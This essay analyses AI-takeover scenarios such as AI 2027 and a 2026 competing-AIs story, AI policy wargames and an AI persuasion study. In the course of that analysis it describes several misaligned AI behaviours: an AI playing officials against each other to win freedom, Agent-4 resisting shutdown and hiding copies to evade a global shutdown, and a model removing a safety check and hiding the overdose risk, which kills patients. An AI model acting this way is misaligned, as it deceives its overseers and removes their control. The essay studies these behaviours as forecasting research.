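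A misaligned AI could exploit this situation without making anything up, by telling the executive about the president's real ambitions and the president about the executive's. It could then help whichever side offered it more freedom, and that side would believe the AI was loyal to it. Rules against human coups would also protect against a misaligned AI, because they would leave it with fewer people to help.

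### How persuasive are real AIs?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on AI persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. They were not told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

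The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
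| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI lost its lead over them only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

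The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at noticing which were false. This fits Agent-5 well, since one of its main advantages is producing arguments and evidence faster than anyone can check them.

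In the fourth experiment, the AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI could change what people did as well as what they said, though the sum involved was tiny.

Most of this influence didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policies, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

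An official who uses an AI adviser talks to it every day, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If the 12.9 points faded at a steady rate over ten months, about 17 per cent of what remained was lost each month. With one such conversation a month, the total effect would approach 74 points if each conversation added another 12.9, but would never exceed 12.9 if each only restored the original effect. The total is probably closer to 12.9, because people who already agree have less room to move, but the experiments can't confirm this.

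The participants were also much easier to persuade than officials would be. Among those who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. If the same rates applied to the six committee members who vote to slow down in *AI 2027*, and each decided independently, an AI would have an 87 per cent chance of winning over the two it needed to reverse the vote. A human would have a 44 to 66 per cent chance. Real committees would rarely reach a stable decision if their members were that easy to persuade.

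Officials have staff, voters and careers to consider, and they may know that the adviser has an interest in the answer. They also hear from opponents, whereas the participants in the experiments heard only one side. Hearing from opponents would protect officials less in *AI 2027*, where the opponents in Washington also get their arguments from Agent-5.

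## What the assumptions did to the outcomes

Agent-5 wins over so many officials partly because Kokotajlo and his co-authors decided it could. Finding out how much such a decision matters would require changing only that decision and seeing whether the story or game ended differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a type of exercise that does this, which the wargaming researcher Bartels calls an "alternative conditions" game. Nobody seems to have published one in which a misaligned AI is a player. The closest substitutes are pairs of scenarios or games that happen to resemble each other.

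### Two stories about Agent-4

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's 2026 competing-AIs scenario end similarly. In both, an aligned American AI bargains in secret with misaligned AIs, Consensus-1 enforces the deal, and the Chinese government falls after its own AI betrays it. But people do much worse in the 2026 scenario, where they and their AI keep only a quarter of space, compared with most of it in the slowdown ending.

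The 2026 scenario borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its author was surprised that the endings were so alike when the middle of the story had gone very differently, and didn't know whether the resemblance came from a lack of imagination or from something true about the world.

The author deliberately made two main changes. Agent-4 resists its shutdown, and OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues put its rivals three to nine months behind. Three smaller changes make alignment slightly easier, the American government's reaction somewhat more competent, and persuasion and manipulation by AIs more important. A reader who praised the AI Futures Project's scenario thought its two main assumptions were Agent-4's resistance and the government's competence, so the main changes aren't obvious even to an attentive reader.

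Five changes that an author can make or leave out allow 32 different stories (2⁵), and only two of them exist. The two main changes alone would need four:

| | Agent-4 accepts its shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| One company far ahead | Slowdown ending: people keep most of space | Not written |
| Three companies almost level | Not written | 2026 scenario: people keep a quarter |

The missing stories matter because the two changes probably have opposite effects. If OpenBrain were far ahead and Agent-4 escaped to China, the United States would have to go back to Agent-3, with no Elara-3 to help it catch up, while DeepCent used Agent-4's discoveries. People might then get much less than a quarter. If the three companies were almost level and Agent-4 accepted its shutdown, the United States would lose its best AI but keep Elara-3, with DeepCent still months behind, and people might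 get nearly everything. Anyone who compares only the two published endings could conclude that competition between companies is bad for people, although in this story it may have prevented a worse outcome for them.

The slowdown ending and the 2026 scenario both end with a single American project, so the number of companies also differs less than it seems. *StanislavKrym's Shortform* summarises the slowdown ending as one in which the leading American company merges with its former rivals. In the 2026 scenario, Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October and buys most of OpenBrain's computing power in November. Competition therefore affects the result mainly through what the companies did in the months before this consolidation.

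The 2026 author thinks close competition makes companies race harder, release powerful models sooner and produce a wider variety of AIs, but gives the racing little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*. Early release matters more. In the scenario, a hospital network has NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, update the software that dispenses its medicines. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that is rarely triggered, and four intensive-care patients die. The company's records show that the AI knew about the risk of overdoses and didn't tell the engineers. Congress then requires AI companies to give the government their weights for testing, and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. By the time the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the public and the government are ready to act on it.

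Each step needs its own assumption. One reader doubted that anyone would remember four deaths for long, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to change policy. The author also assumed a competent government, which may explain the strong response better than the deaths do. The variety of AIs helps people only because Elara-3 turns out to be aligned. A misaligned Elara-3 would have had little reason to tell the White House about the other AIs' offer. The author admits that Elara-3 is aligned partly because the author is optimistic about alignment, a view the rest of the team doesn't fully share.

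Even with every assumption fixed, the story could have ended with people getting anything from all of space to none of it. Kokotajlo thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. He also found it plausible that the treaty would collapse.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

One participant played two versions of the AI Futures exercise that differed mainly in which government was cautious. In "Plan A", the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly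 as the players expected in reality, and the AIs won that game easily.

The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power than China and more influence over other countries. If talks fail, it can accept some risk of an AI takeover, keep racing and probably win. China would probably lose that race, so it is happy with almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. But when China asks for a pause, it has nothing to offer a leading country that doesn't worry about takeover. Even if China is ahead in safety and spends all its resources on catching up in computing power, it can still be in a weak position.

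A simple model shows how much depends on what the American government believes. Suppose it expects to get everything if it races and no AI takes over. Let *p* be the chance of a takeover that it sees in racing, *q* the chance it sees with a pause, and *x* the share of the future it would have to give China in return for a pause. It prefers the pause when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *x*) > 1 − *p*.

If *q* is 5 per cent, a government that sees a 50 per cent risk in racing would give up as much as 47 per cent of the future for a pause. One that sees a 10 per cent risk would give up only about 5 per cent, and one that sees a 5 per cent risk would give up nothing. China's own fear of AI isn't in the formula. That fear would make China more willing to accept a small share, but it can't make an American government offer one if that government isn't worried about AI.

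Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early, and he would like to run this version again to see whether that works. China would have to act quickly, since the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence. It could also try to make racing less attractive to the United States. If the American government sees a 5 per cent risk of takeover, but Chinese threats cut its chance of winning the race from 95 to 60 per cent, it would give up as much as 37 per cent of the future for a pause. In the 2026 scenario, the United States similarly agrees to negotiate after Russia and China warn of a nuclear response. Such threats could also start a war.

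The governments may not be the only reason the two games ended differently. In "Optimal China", the AI sought power within ethical limits. The players draw the AI's goals afresh for each game, and an AI with better goals might have helped the Chinese government get its pause. The other players may also have been more skilful in one game than in the other. Finally, there was only one game of each kind. If the humans had an even chance of winning every game, whatever the governments believed, they would still have a one in four chance of winning "Plan A" and losing "Optimal China".

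Ten sessions would be far more informative. Suppose organisers played each version five times, using the same five AI goals in both, and the humans won five of the ten games. If the version made no difference, the chance that all five victories came in "Plan A" would be one in 252. Ten four-hour sessions would take 40 hours, which seems feasible for a project that has already run more than 30 sessions.

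The organisers also have an interest in the result. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that shares the game's name, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, and Semafor reported that the group is advocating a temporary pause by the two countries. A game in which a pause saves everyone helps the group make that case. The same exercise also produced a defeat, but this is only somewhat reassuring because the plan that failed wasn't the one the group recommends.

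### A shutdown that came too late

In the Washington game based on *AI 2027*, the players judged that they had lost because a very capable AI was still hiding on a handful of computers after a worldwide shutdown that had taken months. Nobody played out what the AI would do next, so the AI's player never had to explain how it would get money and more computers, who would help it, or how it would avoid the people searching for it. The verdict was a forecast based on what the players already believed a superintelligence could do.

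A few more rounds could have tested some of those beliefs. Suppose investigators have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a hidden copy. If the AI needs a year to build enough resources, one copy has a 54 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.95¹²). If it needs three years, the chance falls to 16 per cent. But if five copies are hiding independently, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one lasts three years. The result therefore depends on how many copies escaped, how well they hide and how quickly an AI can grow on a few computers, and players could have argued about each separately.

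Agent-4 reaches a similar position in the 2026 scenario, but the author had to work out what it would do next. Even with its host governments and Deep-2 on its side, it ends up with an estimated 10 per cent chance of taking over.

The Washington players may still have been right. Their AI may have been more capable than Agent-4, and it faced less opposition from other AIs. Agent-4 has to deal with Elara-3, whereas the players had unplugged every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, and one of them thought this had made things worse. People disagree about how much a defender like Elara-3 helps. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that aligned AIs could fight for control just as hard as misaligned ones, so the side with more resources should usually win. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. If he is right, a government that shuts down every AI gives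 up its main advantage over the hidden copy, though it may not have any AI it can trust.

### How strong the evidence is

The table lists the assumptions that seem to have affected the outcomes most, with the best evidence from the exercises for each effect. None of the evidence comes from a controlled comparison.

| Assumption | Works that make it | Direction of its effect | Strength of the evidence |
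|---|---|---|---|
| The AI accepts its shutdown | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Helps people | Authors' judgment; Kokotajlo now calls it a flaw |
| American companies are almost level | 2026 competing-AIs scenario | Helps people if one company's AI is aligned | Author's judgment |
| Alignment is slightly easier | 2026 competing-AIs scenario | Helps people | Author's judgment |
| The American government is cautious and competent | "Plan A" game; to a lesser extent, 2026 competing-AIs scenario | Helps people | Single game and author's judgment |
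| Only China is cautious | "Optimal China" game | Helps the AI | Single game |
| Companies or governments stop before the most advanced AI exists | "Plan A" game; some games of Intelligence Rising | Helps people | Single game and facilitators' memories of 43 others |
| AI advisers are very persuasive | *AI 2027*, 2026 competing-AIs scenario, "Optimal China" game | Helps the AI | Authors' judgment and a single game |
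| A few hidden copies are enough for a takeover | Washington game | Turns a successful shutdown into a defeat | Players' judgment after a single game |
| The AI happens to have good goals | Mowshowitz's 2024 game | Helps people | One player's judgment after a single game |
| AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year | *AI 2027* and the AI Futures games | Probably helps the AI, because people have less time | Authors' judgment |

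The evidence on stopping early comes from the most games, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising didn't assign groups to pause at random. A group that agrees to pause may be better at cooperating in general and might have done well without pausing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the group's ability to cooperate.

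Scenario writers can use morphological analysis to choose their assumptions more systematically, as Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) did. In this method, researchers list the main uncertainties and the possible answers to each, then look for combinations that make sense. This makes it easier to see which assumptions separate one scenario from another. But the writers still have to decide what follows from each combination, and the Centre for Future Generations, where the team works, doesn't claim that others could replicate its approach.

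### Games and scenarios that feed each other

Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on tabletop exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, and the exercise they now run takes its starting point and timetable from that story. Kokotajlo has also cited the exercises when discussing whether the 2026 scenario's sudden treaty and Agent-4's earlier passivity are believable. When a game and a scenario agree, it may be because the idea in one came from the other.

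Some apparent results are starting assumptions. The AI Futures Project reports that most sessions end with the development of superintelligence, but the game's timetable produces it unless the players stop it. The project also reports that every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The players have more influence over these events, although starting the game with a stolen AI and a close race makes them more likely.

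Intelligence Rising has no AI player, but its designers wrote the rules years before *AI 2027* appeared, so it offers better support on other points. Its players stole weights and secrets many times, often without the victims noticing until the end. This adds more to the case for worrying about theft than another AI Futures session would.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information is left when observations resemble each other. If *n* sessions have an average correlation of *ρ* (rho) between their results, they are worth about

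*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sessions. With an invented correlation of 0.3, 30 sessions are worth about 3.1 independent ones and 100 sessions about 3.3. No number of further sessions would get above 3.34. A second team with its own assumptions could add more than the first team's next 70 games.

Many of the same people are also involved in more than one of these projects. The AI Futures Project thanks Adler and Mowshowitz, who both wrote accounts of playing its exercise, for reviewing *AI 2027*. It also thanks Daan Juijn, who co-authored the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and gave feedback on the 2026 scenario too. This is normal in a small field, and reviewers don't have to agree with what they review. The same list includes Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of predictions that AGI is close. Still, there are fewer independent opinions than scenarios and games. Gruetzemacher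 and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own games so that researchers can compare the results.

The public record of the games is also thin. The participant in "Plan A" and "Optimal China" was bound by the Chatham House Rule, which lets people share what was said at a meeting but not who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether an experienced diplomat or a student played China. The AI Futures Project has described the results of its sessions only in words like "sometimes" and "in a few cases". Players are probably also more likely to write about a dramatic game than a dull one. A list of every session's AI goals, main decisions and outcome would tell outsiders much more without identifying the players.

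### What the predictions for 2025 can test

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the first year of *AI 2027* with real events, a check that doesn't depend on anyone's role-playing. Progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65 per cent figure is an average of widely different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, so the gain was less than a fifth of what they expected. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they predicted. The team averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Counting every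 prediction equally instead gives 75 per cent.

The team used the result to adjust its timetable. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65 per cent of the speed, reaching that transition would take 32 to 51 months, until between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team also expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which moves the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

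A slower pace could change the outcome of a game. "Optimal China" begins nine months before superintelligence. At 65 per cent of that pace, China would have about 14 months, and the bolder strategy Kokotajlo had in mind would have more time to work.

The grading also supports the 2026 scenario's assumption of a close race. The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in *AI 2027*. One reader objected that no company is clearly in the lead any more because different companies are ahead in different areas. Either way, a close race is now a more realistic starting point, but the grading can't show whether it helps or harms people.

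The predictions for 2025 about the AI's behaviour were too easy to be a good test. They covered how training gives an AI drives, how companies use a Spec and why nobody can tell whether an AI's honesty is deep or shallow. The AI Futures Project says much of this was already true when it published the scenario. A riskier prediction was that real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The team names the "MechaHitler" incident as a possible exception, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, partly because users had prompted it.

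In AI 2027, Agent-4 doesn't start plotting until September 2027. The events of 2025 could be equally likely whether AI goes on to deceive its developers or is merely unreliable, and if so, they give no reason to favour either possibility. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are more relevant because they worked together against their developer's wishes, but they had no long-term plan like Agent-4's.

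A game can match the real pace of AI progress by accident. Intelligence Rising's designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to get players used to the idea that progress might surprise them. The faster pace also kept the game's world politics familiar. To the designers' dismay, real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates. This match doesn't make any other part of the game more realistic, including the roll that decides whether an AI is safe.

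### What a single game can show

One game can be enough to show that people have overlooked something, although estimating how likely an outcome is takes many independent games. In "Optimal China", non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new AI chips, even more important. If the world owns as many chips as Taiwan makes in 20 months, a month's production adds 5 per cent to the stock. If missiles then destroy 60 per cent of the stock, the same production adds 12.5 per cent to what is left. A participant pointed out that a much more efficient kind of AI could have a similar effect without any attack if it needed new chips.

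This argument doesn't depend on who played China or what the AI wanted, so a reader can check it without trusting the game. Similarly, the Washington game raised the practical question of how long a worldwide shutdown would take and which defensive AIs governments would lose. Governments could answer it without first agreeing on what a superintelligence could do from a few hidden computers.

Games can also expose disagreements that a single author wouldn't notice. Players of Intelligence Rising often refused to believe that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators weren't sure whether this was good judgment or a failure of imagination, since the East India Company once dominated much of its world. A player in "Optimal China" and Kokotajlo disagree about how much China could have achieved, and the next group to play it can try his strategy.

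Writing a scenario can have the same benefit. The 2026 story left its author more convinced that work on monitoring AI chips is important, because the treaty succeeds only if people have developed the necessary technology beforehand. That conclusion would hold under many different plots, since almost any agreement to limit AI needs a way to detect cheating.

The AI Futures Project has offered at least $250 to anyone who changes the project's mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The two unwritten stories about Agent-4 would be worth commissioning, preferably from someone who hasn't worked with the project.
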